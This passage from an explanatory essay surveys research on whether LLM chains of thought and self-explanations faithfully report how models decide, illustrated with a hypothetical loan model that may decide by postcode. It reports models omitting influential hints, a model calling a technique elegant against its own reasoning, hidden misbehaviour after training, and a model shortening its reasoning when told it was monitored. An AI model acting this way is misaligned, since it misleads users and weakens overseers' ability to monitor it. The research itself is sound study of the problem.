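Another kind of experiment alters the chain of thought while keeping the prompt the same. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether information from the prompt reaches the answer through the reasoning text or bypasses it. If the information bypasses the text, the text may agree perfectly with the answer without having contributed to it.

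The bank's model might produce this chain of thought: "Her payments are 900. That is 37.5% of her income. Our limit is 35%, so I should refuse." A researcher can cut the text off after the first sentence and make the model answer immediately. She can also change 37.5% to 17.5% and let the model continue, or replace the whole passage with three dots. If the model refuses in every case, the refusal didn't depend on the calculation.

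In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested how much Claude models' answers depended on their chains of thought by truncating the text, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the wording. The dependence varied substantially from task to task, so no single figure can describe it for a whole model.

In a 2025 paper described in Quanta Magazine, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps that leading open reasoning models wrote for maths problems had "minimal causal impact" on the answers. Removing half the steps barely hurt performance. The models may still have used some of those steps, as in the earlier example of the square root of 144.

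The laboratory of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, replaced a model's correct reasoning texts with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. The laboratory also found that models trained only on correct texts sometimes wrote invalid reasoning and then gave the right solution. In 2024, researchers at New York University had already shown that strings of dots could substitute for a readable chain of thought in some conditions.

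Kambhampati argues that the model performs "approximate retrieval" on its training material, a process between pattern matching and reasoning. In his account, the extra tokens make the model more likely to produce a suitable answer, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory. They help if they lead to such an answer, whether or not they form a valid argument. In a 2026 position paper, his group asks researchers to stop calling these tokens reasoning or thinking.

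The swapped texts show that reasoning text can be useful without being meaningful, but not that it is meaningless in any particular product. The researchers who spoke to Quanta accepted that findings from small open models may not extend to the newest commercial ones. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) also suggests that right answers after wrong reasoning can be a temporary stage of training. It measured how much more often models got the final answer right than the whole sequence of steps. This gap opened during training and closed again late on, depending on the difficulty of the task and the mix of training data. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view to Kambhampati and says that the company's model reasons "like a human would", though he offered no faithfulness test in support.

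### The reply from Zaman and Srivastava

At the ACL conference in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava objected that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. The professor's opinion, for example, may influence the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions him.

One study first reproduced a discouraging result: on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought behind switched answers did not mention the hint. It then applied two other tests to the chains of thought that had failed this one. The first replaced the text with three dots, and the text passed if the answer changed. The second altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, and the text passed if unlearning any step changed the answer the model gives without writing a chain of thought.

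Pass rates varied widely. With the smallest Llama model, the dots changed the answer in up to 60% of cases, and at least half of the texts the researchers could evaluate passed the unlearning test. The Gemma model did better on the dots test and worse on the unlearning test. The unlearning test is lenient, since a text needs only one influential step to pass.

Their strongest evidence separates the hint's two routes. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains of thought that the model writes for each, where $c_h$ doesn't mention the hint, and let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaged over questions,

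$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

As an invented example, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% when the prompt contains no hint and the reasoning text was written without one. Adding the hint but keeping that text raises the probability to 40%, a direct effect of 30 points. Leaving out the hint but using the text written under its influence gives 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points. In the second case, the model isn't given the professor's opinion, but the text still makes his answer more likely.

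Zaman and Srivastava found significant indirect effects for the professor hint on all three small models, and in several settings on two larger ones. When the hint gave the answer in a tag, the direct effect usually dominated, as one would expect if the model takes the answer from the tag and writes reasoning to fit it.

This is a good reply to the claim that a chain of thought is merely decoration, but it offers readers little reassurance. Suppose the bank's model describes payments of 37.5% as "worryingly high" for one postcode and "manageable" for another, and decides accordingly. The postcode influences the answer through the text, so the text passes the causal test. Yet the applicant sees only a sober assessment of her debts, with no sign that her postcode affected it.

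The reply also argues that the omissions come from a lack of space. The researchers sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% at 16 samples for the Gemma model but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. When the hint was black squares marking an option, or an answer in a tag, more samples made little difference for any of the three.

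Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise counts against the idea that the model mentions the hint only occasionally and by chance. But this measure can never fall as $k$ grows. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its texts would reach 89% at 16 samples, and one that almost never mentioned it would stay flat. The curves fit that description. A user also sees one chain of thought, not the best of 16. The Anthropic finding that texts omitting the hint were longer is also hard to reconcile with the explanation that models leave it out for lack of space.

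The researchers report a measurement problem in their study. When they checked the model used to detect whether a text mentioned the hint, only 36% of its positive classifications were correct, and it found only 31% of the true mentions. They repeated the dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### When the model needs the text

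Another argument for trusting a chain of thought applies to difficult tasks. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it has to write down intermediate results when a problem takes many dependent steps. Deleting those results should then ruin the answer, and a person who reads them should be able to follow at least part of the work.

This is plausible for a long calculation, although Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text in a form that human readers cannot interpret. The bigger limitation is that the argument applies only to hard steps. A model may need to write out the multiplication of two large numbers, but it can mark an applicant down for her postcode without writing anything about it. Its chain of thought could therefore include every line of a difficult affordability calculation and still omit the prejudice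 that changed the decision.

A hint may begin to influence a model before the model writes any reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal values, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied before the reasoning predicted this as well as an LLM that read the entire chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better than the LLM.

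### What each result entitles a reader to believe

If a hint changed the answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the text is an incomplete account of that answer, whether the hint acted through the text or around it. Zaman and Srivastava correct the mistaken inference that the written steps therefore did nothing. If altering the text changes the answer, the text was part of the process, but it may still be misleading about what shaped the answer. If altering the text doesn't change the answer, the model didn't need that text on that occasion, but it may have used the text while having another way to reach the same answer.

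These results give a rough idea of how much to infer when a chain of thought doesn't mention a factor, though they can't certify the particular chain of thought on a user's screen. Suppose the bank's model refuses 200 applicants, and the postcode made the difference for 100 of them. If the model discloses the postcode's influence in 25% of those 100 cases, 25 chains of thought mention it and 175 don't. The postcode still decided 75 of those 175 cases, or 43%. An auditor would have put the chance at 50% before reading anything, so the missing mention tells her almost nothing. With a disclosure rate of 90%, the figure would fall to 10 out of 110, or 9%, and a missing mention would be useful evidence that the postcode hadn't decided the case.

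Mention of a factor is more useful than its absence. If the postcode is described as a bad risk in a chain of thought, the bank has good reason to rerun the application with a different postcode.

An October 2026 editorial in *Nature Machine Intelligence* similarly argued, according to TecnoAndroid, that readers should not assume the written steps match the underlying process, and should examine a plausible explanation rather than treat it as proof of what happened inside the system. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers who use a chain of thought as evidence should test whether it represents the model's decision process and report the result. A bank that shows one to its customers could reasonably do the same, for example by testing whether the text reveals the influence of a customer's postcode.

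### Summaries and final answers

The chain of thought may leave out part of the basis for an answer, and a reasoning summary may then leave out part of the chain of thought. If the bank's summaries dropped 10 of the 25 mentions of the postcode, only 15 refusals in 200 would carry a warning. A summary can also add things, for example by turning a hesitant, circular passage into three confident steps that are reasonable but don't quite match what the model wrote.

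Gema, Young, and Zaman and Srivastava all worked with open models whose raw reasoning they could read, so their disclosure rates do not directly measure what summaries disclose. Testing a summary would require checking the raw reasoning against the known influence and the summary against the raw reasoning. Outsiders cannot do the second check while developers withhold the raw reasoning.

The research organisation METR found a case in which Claude's reasoning contradicted its answer. A user had asked whether a certain coding technique was the more elegant choice. Claude disagreed in its chain of thought but called the technique elegant in its answer, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Αλυσίδες σκέψεις* (2025) recounts from the Financial Times. METR could see the contradiction because it had the reasoning, but a summary written to lead smoothly into the answer would have removed it.

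A user who sees no reasoning is even worse off. Young searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for words connected with the hints. About 87.5% of the chains of thought contained them, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, which they can do without mentioning the hint. Either way, commercial products usually hide the part of the output that contains the disclosure.

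One advantage of hiding the raw text is that the company is under less pressure to train the model to make it presentable. OpenAI found that a model trained not to write about misbehaviour in its chain of thought could keep misbehaving without mentioning it. A company that shows customers a separate summary can clean up that summary without training the model to change its chain of thought.

### What developers reported in 2026

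Developers mostly assess their models' reasoning for monitorability, which is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect a particular kind of behaviour. This is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a chain of thought could omit most of what influenced an answer and still reliably reveal attempts to cheat.

OpenAI's safety overview for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying system card calls the decrease "substantial". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* also quotes a finding that the decline appears at most output lengths, so it is not only because Astra writes less. In one evaluation, merely telling the model that a monitor was present could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately, according to the passage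 of the card that Gizmodo quotes.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute raises doubts about the model checking the reasoning as well as the reasoning itself. In a simulated security exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra examined records of actions in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full chain of thought, Exame reports. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain why the checking model did worse with the reasoning. The institute says models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, and the institute believes this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

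Other experiments, which Exame attributes to papers at ICML 2026, found cases where reading the chain of thought exposed problems that the actions alone did not. The British result is a single comparison of unknown size, so it can't establish which outcome is typical, but it does show that a checker can do worse with the model's reasoning than without it.

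## Explanations given after the answer

Changing a reason that a model wrote after its answer reveals nothing about the answer, which was already fixed. Researchers can instead test whether the reason helps people predict what the model will do. If the bank's model really refused the applicant because of her debts, someone who knows this should be better at predicting its decision on a similar application.

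### The prediction test

Simulatability is how well a reader of a model's explanation can predict the model's answers to similar inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that answers yes when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can. A reader would expect it to answer yes for penguins too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, although both answers are correct. Chen and colleagues found that LLMs' explanations often led to wrong predictions, and that more plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate ones.

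Accuracy alone is hard to interpret, because an observer can often guess the answer without any explanation. Later studies therefore have the observer predict twice. The observer first sees the original question, the model's answer and a counterfactual input, and guesses the model's answer to that input. The observer then guesses again with the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible and call the result normalized simulatability gain:

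$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If observers predict correctly 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30, a 30% reduction in errors. A six-point rise from 50% would be a gain of only 0.12. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means that the explanations made the observers' predictions less accurate.

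The test suits questions with a few fixed answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that the test is harder to apply to free text. If a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that its summary of an article on the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but can't predict the exact wording.

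### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

Hint tests work only on models that follow hints, and Mayne and colleagues argue that newer models increasingly resist them. Their own study works without hints, using 1,000 pairs of similar questions from each of seven datasets. Six datasets describe people, and the model predicts heart disease, diabetes, a return of breast cancer, resignation from a job, income or the response to a bank's marketing. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars.

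In the six datasets about people, the two descriptions in a pair differ in at most two details. Both come from the dataset, which avoids impossible cases. When the researchers tried Matton and colleagues' method of changing one concept at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five LLMs as the observers. Every model's explanations improved the observers' accuracy. The increases ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%.

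Observers with higher initial scores improved less. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, while Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%. These gains are about 23% and 34% of the possible improvement, so even the normalized score depends partly on which model is the observer.

The gain also depends on the subject, averaging 43% on the diabetes questions and 6% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models made the predictions worse, and the gain for the 12-billion-parameter version was −30%.

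Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining error. An observer who knew Gemma 3 27B's most common answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 91%, compared with the actual gain of 35%.

For the Qwen models, the researchers also compared these explanations with the raw chains of thought. The explanations helped the observers more, even though they averaged 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722. One likely reason is that the researchers prompted the models to explain the most important factors, which can be hard to find in a chain of thought.

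### When another model writes the explanation

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models in each family.

| Family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Share of the gain that remained |
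|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanation was better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed that she was new, and Claude stressed her low pay and junior position for her age and education. The researchers then changed her description to include a postgraduate degree and three to five years with the company. GPT-5.2 changed its prediction and Claude did not. All five observers predicted each model's response correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

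Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent but small, since about nine-tenths of the gain remained when other models' explanations were substituted. Those models were explaining their own answers, which happened to match the target model's. The experiment doesn't test whether an outsider who had studied hundreds of the target model's decisions could explain them better than the model does.

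### Which came first

The researchers randomly varied whether a model wrote its answer or its explanation first, but they report no separate results for the two orders. This limits what the study can show about displays that give a reason after the answer. When the explanation came first, the model could use it to reach the answer, as it can with a chain of thought. An average gain of 30% could mean 30% in both orders, or 50% when the explanation came first and 10% when it came second.

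The 11% to 37% figure therefore supports a claim about self-explanations in general, but not about how much an explanation written after the answer helps. Most of the models also reasoned before writing either the answer or the explanation, so even an explanation that came second could draw on that earlier reasoning.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, separately tested chains of thought and justifications written after the answer. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. With a weaker LLM as the observer, the chains of thought raised prediction accuracy by 30.2 percentage points and the later justifications by 31.5. With a stronger observer, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. Explanations written after the answer were evidently no less useful for prediction, at least with these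 older models.

The size of these improvements is less certain than their similarity. The LLM observers could decline to guess, and on one set of questions the weaker observer scored 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Declining probably counted as an error, so the explanations may have raised the score partly by making the observer decline less often.

People gained much less from explanations. Hong and Roth's 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a normalized gain of about 5%. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Mayne and colleagues had no human observers, so the larger gains they found may not carry over to people reading explanations on a screen.

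### Explanations that misled every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. The rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. The label is slightly too strong because the definition doesn't require the observers to have been right beforehand, so some of these explanations may only have failed to correct a mistake.

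The clearest example comes from the moral dilemmas. A car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, which kills the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. GPT-5.2 explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving, and Claude cited a principle against actively causing harm. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, both models chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions.

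Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain a single reversal. Chance is less likely to explain why two models from different companies reversed in the same direction.

Another case is closer to the refused loan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its explanation named her occupation as the dominant factor and discussed the gender pay gap. The explanation didn't mention race or marital status, but when the researchers made her Black and divorced, the prediction changed to no. Because they changed both details at once, the result can't show which of them mattered.

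Mayne and colleagues then checked which details, when changed, were associated with more of these failures. On the income questions, failures were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. They conclude that the main problem is the models' poor descriptions of how they use relevant facts, rather than concealed social bias.

That conclusion calls for caution, because a detail that rarely changes the answer can look harmless on this measure. Suppose changing a person's race alters the model's answer in 7 of 100 pairs, and the explanations never mention race. All five observers are wrong on those 7 pairs, and at least one is right on each of the other 93. If 7% of explanations also mislead every observer when race stays the same, race appears to have no effect on the rate, even though the explanations left it out every time it changed the answer.

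### Stating what would change the answer

A model can also give a counterfactual self-explanation, which states an edit to the input that would have changed its answer, such as "I would have approved you if your payments had been 200." Anyone with access to the model can check this by making the edit and running the model again.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The two tasks were to classify a film review as positive or negative and to determine whether one sentence followed from another. Each model first gave its answer, then changed the text as little as it could to reverse that answer, and finally classified the rewritten text.

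The share of edits that reversed the answer ranged from 3% to 96.5%. Both extremes came from Llama models judging film reviews. The 1-billion-parameter model had the lowest share, and the 8-billion-parameter model had the highest under a different prompt.

The prompt could also make an explanation look better without making it more faithful. In one version, the model first listed the words responsible for its answer and then changed only those. Its edits usually became smaller and more closely matched the evidence human annotators marked, but they didn't reverse the answer more reliably than edits made with the first answer still in the conversation.

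A reversal may reveal little about the original decision. In the paper's illustration, a review calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging, and the edited version praises it on all three points. Any reader could have made that edit, and it doesn't show which criticism the model relied on. The study's edits generally stayed close to the original text, but nobody can search every possible rewording of ordinary prose for the smallest one that works.

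Harry Mayne also led an earlier study, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which solved this problem with simple numerical data. The researchers used descriptions with only two to four details and recorded each model's answer to every combination, so they could find the smallest change that would reverse any answer.

When seven models were asked only for an edit to an input that would change their prediction, the edit nearly always worked but was much larger than necessary. Asked how a house would have to differ for its predicted price to exceed $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 often chose the largest possible house with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When the models were asked for the smallest edit that would work, the success rate on an income task fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest edit more than 32% of the time on any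 task. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, likewise found that models' predictions for the edited inputs often didn't match the outcomes the edits were meant to produce.

For the loan applicant, an overly large edit might be "We would have approved you with no debts and an income of 20,000." This is probably true, but it gives her no realistic target. "We would have approved you with payments of 850" would be much more useful, but the experiment suggests that a model is much less reliable at producing such statements.

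### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Kalyvas and colleagues found a strong relationship between a model's size and the share of its edits that worked, which rose by about 12 percentage points on average with each doubling of size. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found mixed trends, but the two sets of figures are more compatible than these descriptions make them seem.

| Models and measure | Results from smallest to largest |
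|---|---|
| Llama 3, film reviews, edits that worked under the basic prompt | 1B: 3%; 3B: 44%; 8B: 80%; 70B: 82% |
| Llama 3, sentence task, edits that worked under the basic prompt | 1B: 22%; 3B: 21%; 8B: 65%; 70B: 87% |
| Qwen 3, normalized simulatability gain | 0.6B: 11%; 1.7B: 16%; 4B: 24%; 8B: 29%; 14B: 34%; 32B: 36% |
| Gemma 3, normalized simulatability gain | 1B: 18%; 4B: 37%; 12B: 34%; 27B: 35% |

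(B stands for billion parameters.)

Most of the improvement comes from the step up from very small models. The Llama results on the sentence task are a partial exception, since they kept rising up to 70 billion parameters. This pattern isn't visible in the average gain of 12 points per doubling, and a gain that large can't continue for a model whose edits already work 95% of the time.

More capable commercial models did not consistently have larger gains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gain of 34%, compared with 27% for the smaller Haiku and 28% for the more capable Opus. The three GPT-5 models were all between 33% and 35%. Longer reasoning helped Sonnet slightly and made no clear difference to GPT-5.2.

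Earlier research was divided too. Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Siegel and colleagues found more faithful explanations in larger models, Matton and colleagues found the opposite, and Parcalabescu and Frank found no consistent trend. A bank that replaces a tiny model with a medium-sized one can probably expect better explanations, but these studies give little reason to expect the same from upgrading a leading commercial model.

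### From prediction to faithfulness

Mayne, Kang and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior. Even if this is true, an explanation that helps may not be faithful.

Suppose the bank's model decides by postcode alone but always cites debts. The bank tests the explanation on 100 other applications. The model refuses all 50 from the applicant's area and approves all 50 from elsewhere. Debts are high in 40 of the applications from the applicant's area and in 10 of the others. An observer who believes the explanation will predict refusal when debts are high and approval otherwise, and will be right 80 times. If observers without the explanation are right 60 times, the gain is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50. This is higher than the average gain for any of the 18 models, even though the explanation cites a factor that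 the model does not use.

Limiting each pair to two differences reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because debts and postcode can change together. Taking the pairs from existing records keeps them realistic but also preserves the correlations that make a false explanation useful.

An explanation can also help by correcting an observer's bias. Without explanations, the observers in the study predicted changed answers too often. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a new answer in 35% of the cases in which the model had kept its old one, but in only 18% with explanations. A list of six solid reasons for a decision might persuade an observer that a small alteration won't reverse it, even if the model used none of them.

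Explanations borrowed from other models also improve prediction, which suggests that much of the gain may be of this general kind. It could also mean that different models often decide for the same reasons, in which case a borrowed explanation may be accurate. A model's own explanation improves prediction by at most 4.3 points more than a borrowed one, and this difference is better evidence of faithfulness than the full gain. Hong and Roth are more cautious and state that explanations can improve prediction while being persuasive rather than diagnostic.

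A faithful explanation can also fail the test. "We refused you because of your postcode" may be true, but an observer can't work out from it which other postcodes the model would accept. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the instructions required a choice. If so, the explanation was faithful but didn't help an observer predict the model's other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't assess such a case without running the model repeatedly.

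### What an average means for one applicant

In the example of observers who improve from 80% to 86%, the explanations might have corrected six predictions in every hundred and spoiled none, or corrected 14 and spoiled eight. The gain is 0.30 either way, so the refused applicant can't tell from it whether her explanation would correct a prediction or spoil one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues say their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

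The models' stated confidence doesn't help a reader much. Explanations with high confidence raised observers' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, and those with medium confidence by 10.2. Explanations with low confidence raised it by only 4.5 points, but the models rarely reported low confidence.

She also has a narrower question than the observers, who had to predict every answer, including the many that stayed the same. She wants to know what would turn her refusal into an approval. The published averages for gpt-oss-20b don't show whether explanations helped or hurt on that kind of question. If half of the altered inputs left the answer unchanged, the explanations raised the model's detection of real changes from 69% to 74%. If three-quarters did, they lowered it from 74% to 66%, even though the model's overall accuracy rose by 11 points.

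## Whether a model can know why it answered as it did

A model's own explanations help observers predict its answers slightly more than another model's explanations do. This could mean that the model has some access to how it decided, or only that it is more similar to itself than to other models. Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2024 that such access is impossible.

### The case against self-explanation

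In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) makes a three-premise argument about a model that is asked to explain an answer it has already given.

1. The explanation comes from another run of the process that produced the answer, in which the model predicts one token after another.
2. A real explanation would draw on facts about how the model produced the answer, such as its training data, its parameters or its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text).
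3. The model cannot access those facts when it writes the explanation.

He concludes that the explanation cannot reflect the process, "accurately or otherwise". It is more output, and there is no more reason to believe it than to believe the answer. He calls it an "exoplanation" because it is outside what it appears to explain. In his view, requesting the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may change the answer, but the explanation still isn't based on the mechanism.

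A model's answer and its explanation come from the same process, but this does little to show that the explanation is accurate. An accounting program can calculate a total and also print a log of its steps, and the log is reliable because the program prints values it stored during the calculation. An LLM writes its explanation in a later run, so the explanation's reliability depends on what information that run receives.

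The demand for facts about the mechanism is too strict, since a stated reason can be faithful without describing the calculation behind it. Sarkar accepts that people explain their behaviour without referring to neurons, and that their explanations usually serve everyday needs. He also says that counterfactual explanations have nothing to do with causal mechanisms, which goes too far. If a bank tells an applicant, "We would have approved you at another address", it hasn't described its model, but the statement is true only if a different address would have changed the model's decision.

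A model could therefore give a faithful reason without reading its own parameters. For the reason to be a report and not a lucky guess, the model's explanation would have to depend on an internal state that differs according to whether the postcode affected its answer.

### What later tokens can read

The premise that the model has no access to such states is the weakest of the three. An LLM reading an application computes activations for each token and revises them layer by layer. By the time it writes "refuse", those activations contain intermediate results that led to the decision. When it later writes an explanation, components called attention heads let each new token draw on the activations of earlier tokens.

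This is compatible with the whiteboard analogy, in which only the text carries over. The same model given the same text produces the same activations for the earlier tokens, so it doesn't matter whether the system stores them or recomputes them.

The access is limited, though. Attention heads in a given layer can read only what the model had computed for earlier tokens by that layer. Results computed in late layers for one token reach only the late layers of the next, where little computation remains. The heads can't look up the training data or inspect the parameters.

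A language model has no access to the random draw that selects each token. If the model gave "refuse" a probability of 70% and "approve" 30%, it might recover those odds while generating later tokens, but nothing in the network explains why the draw came out as it did. If the service deletes the model's reasoning between turns, the activations for that reasoning are lost too.

Even if earlier states are available, the model may not use them. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. The model was asked to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model typically said the word was an accident.

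Lindsey repeated the test after adding the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the earlier text. Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to claim it had meant to say the word. Adding the pattern after the forced reply had no similar effect. The model evidently checked the word against a state it had computed before the word appeared, which is the kind of access that Sarkar rules out.

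But in Lindsey's examples the model also made up a reason why "bread" had come to mind. Its earlier state supported its claim that the word was its own, but not the reason it gave.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model misreported its own steps. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. They then traced the internal patterns that contributed to the answer and found two parallel paths.

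One path estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a total near 92. The other path found the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. That method gives 95, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it.

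Anthropic suggests that the mismatch between how the model adds and how it explains addition comes from training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to add "in its head" without such examples. It developed its own method, and nothing in this account would make the explanation match it.

Anthropic says its technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the model could have carried the 1 in a part the researchers didn't see. It also says that some of what the technique shows may come from the tools rather than the model. The question "How did you get that?" is ambiguous too, since someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 might answer it by showing why that is true. Still, a user who took Claude's reply as an account of how it did the calculation would probably be wrong.

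### The shoppers and the stockings

People also give confident but mistaken accounts of their own decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers cited qualities of the fabric, such as its knit or sheerness. Nobody mentioned the position, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had any effect.

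Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by relying on a theory of what usually causes such choices, not by observing how they decided. Good fabric, for example, is a more sensible reason to choose a pair of stockings than its position on the right. They expected people to identify the real cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible. They also argued that an onlooker would often give the same reasons as the person who made the choice.

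LLMs behave similarly. Models that had learned from a run of examples to favour option A justified their choices without mentioning the pattern in the examples. Explanations from other models were also about nine-tenths as useful for predicting a model's answers as its own explanations, much as an onlooker's reasons might be for predicting a person's choices. Fluent, sensible reasons are therefore weak evidence that the person or model giving them has access to how the decision was made.

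The comparison with shoppers fails in other ways. Shoppers can draw on their experience of earlier purchases, while a model learns how to explain choices largely from text written by people, including their mistaken explanations. A shopper's state at the moment of choosing cannot be recovered, whereas a model can still use its earlier activations when generating later tokens, and researchers can examine them.

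A model's explanations are also easier to check than a person's. A bank can rerun an application with a different postcode and no memory of the first run, but nobody could make a shopper forget her first choice and choose again from the same stockings in a new order. So the fact that people also rationalise is a poor excuse for a bank not to check its model's explanations.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know some of what is in their own minds, such as what they are paying attention to and what they plan to do. They doubted that people have access to the process that turns such contents into a decision. Experiments on LLMs suggest a similar division.

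### Models that predict themselves

Binder and colleagues tested self-knowledge by training one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and training other models to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the others did. Lindsey reports that Binder and colleagues concluded from this that the model had privileged access to its own internal representations.

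Song and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. Models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and each model resembles itself most. The researchers found no self-prediction advantage beyond what this similarity would produce. A bank's model, for example, might predict its own decision by reacting to the application the same way again, so it could predict the outcome correctly without any information about the reason for it.

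Models seem worse at predicting their reasons than their outputs. Laine and colleagues gave models situations in which two rules applied equally well and asked which rule they would use. All the models performed only marginally above chance, although several had predicted their own outputs somewhat well.

Plunkett and colleagues got better results by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes, so that the reasons for the choices were known. In a lending decision, for example, a model might give debts three times as much weight as income. The models then reported the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved the reports.

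Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have worked them out from common sense. This is good evidence that a model can describe a general tendency it has learned. It is weaker evidence that a model can explain a single answer, since a model could correctly report that it gives the postcode little weight even though the postcode decided one borderline application.

### Detecting a planted concept

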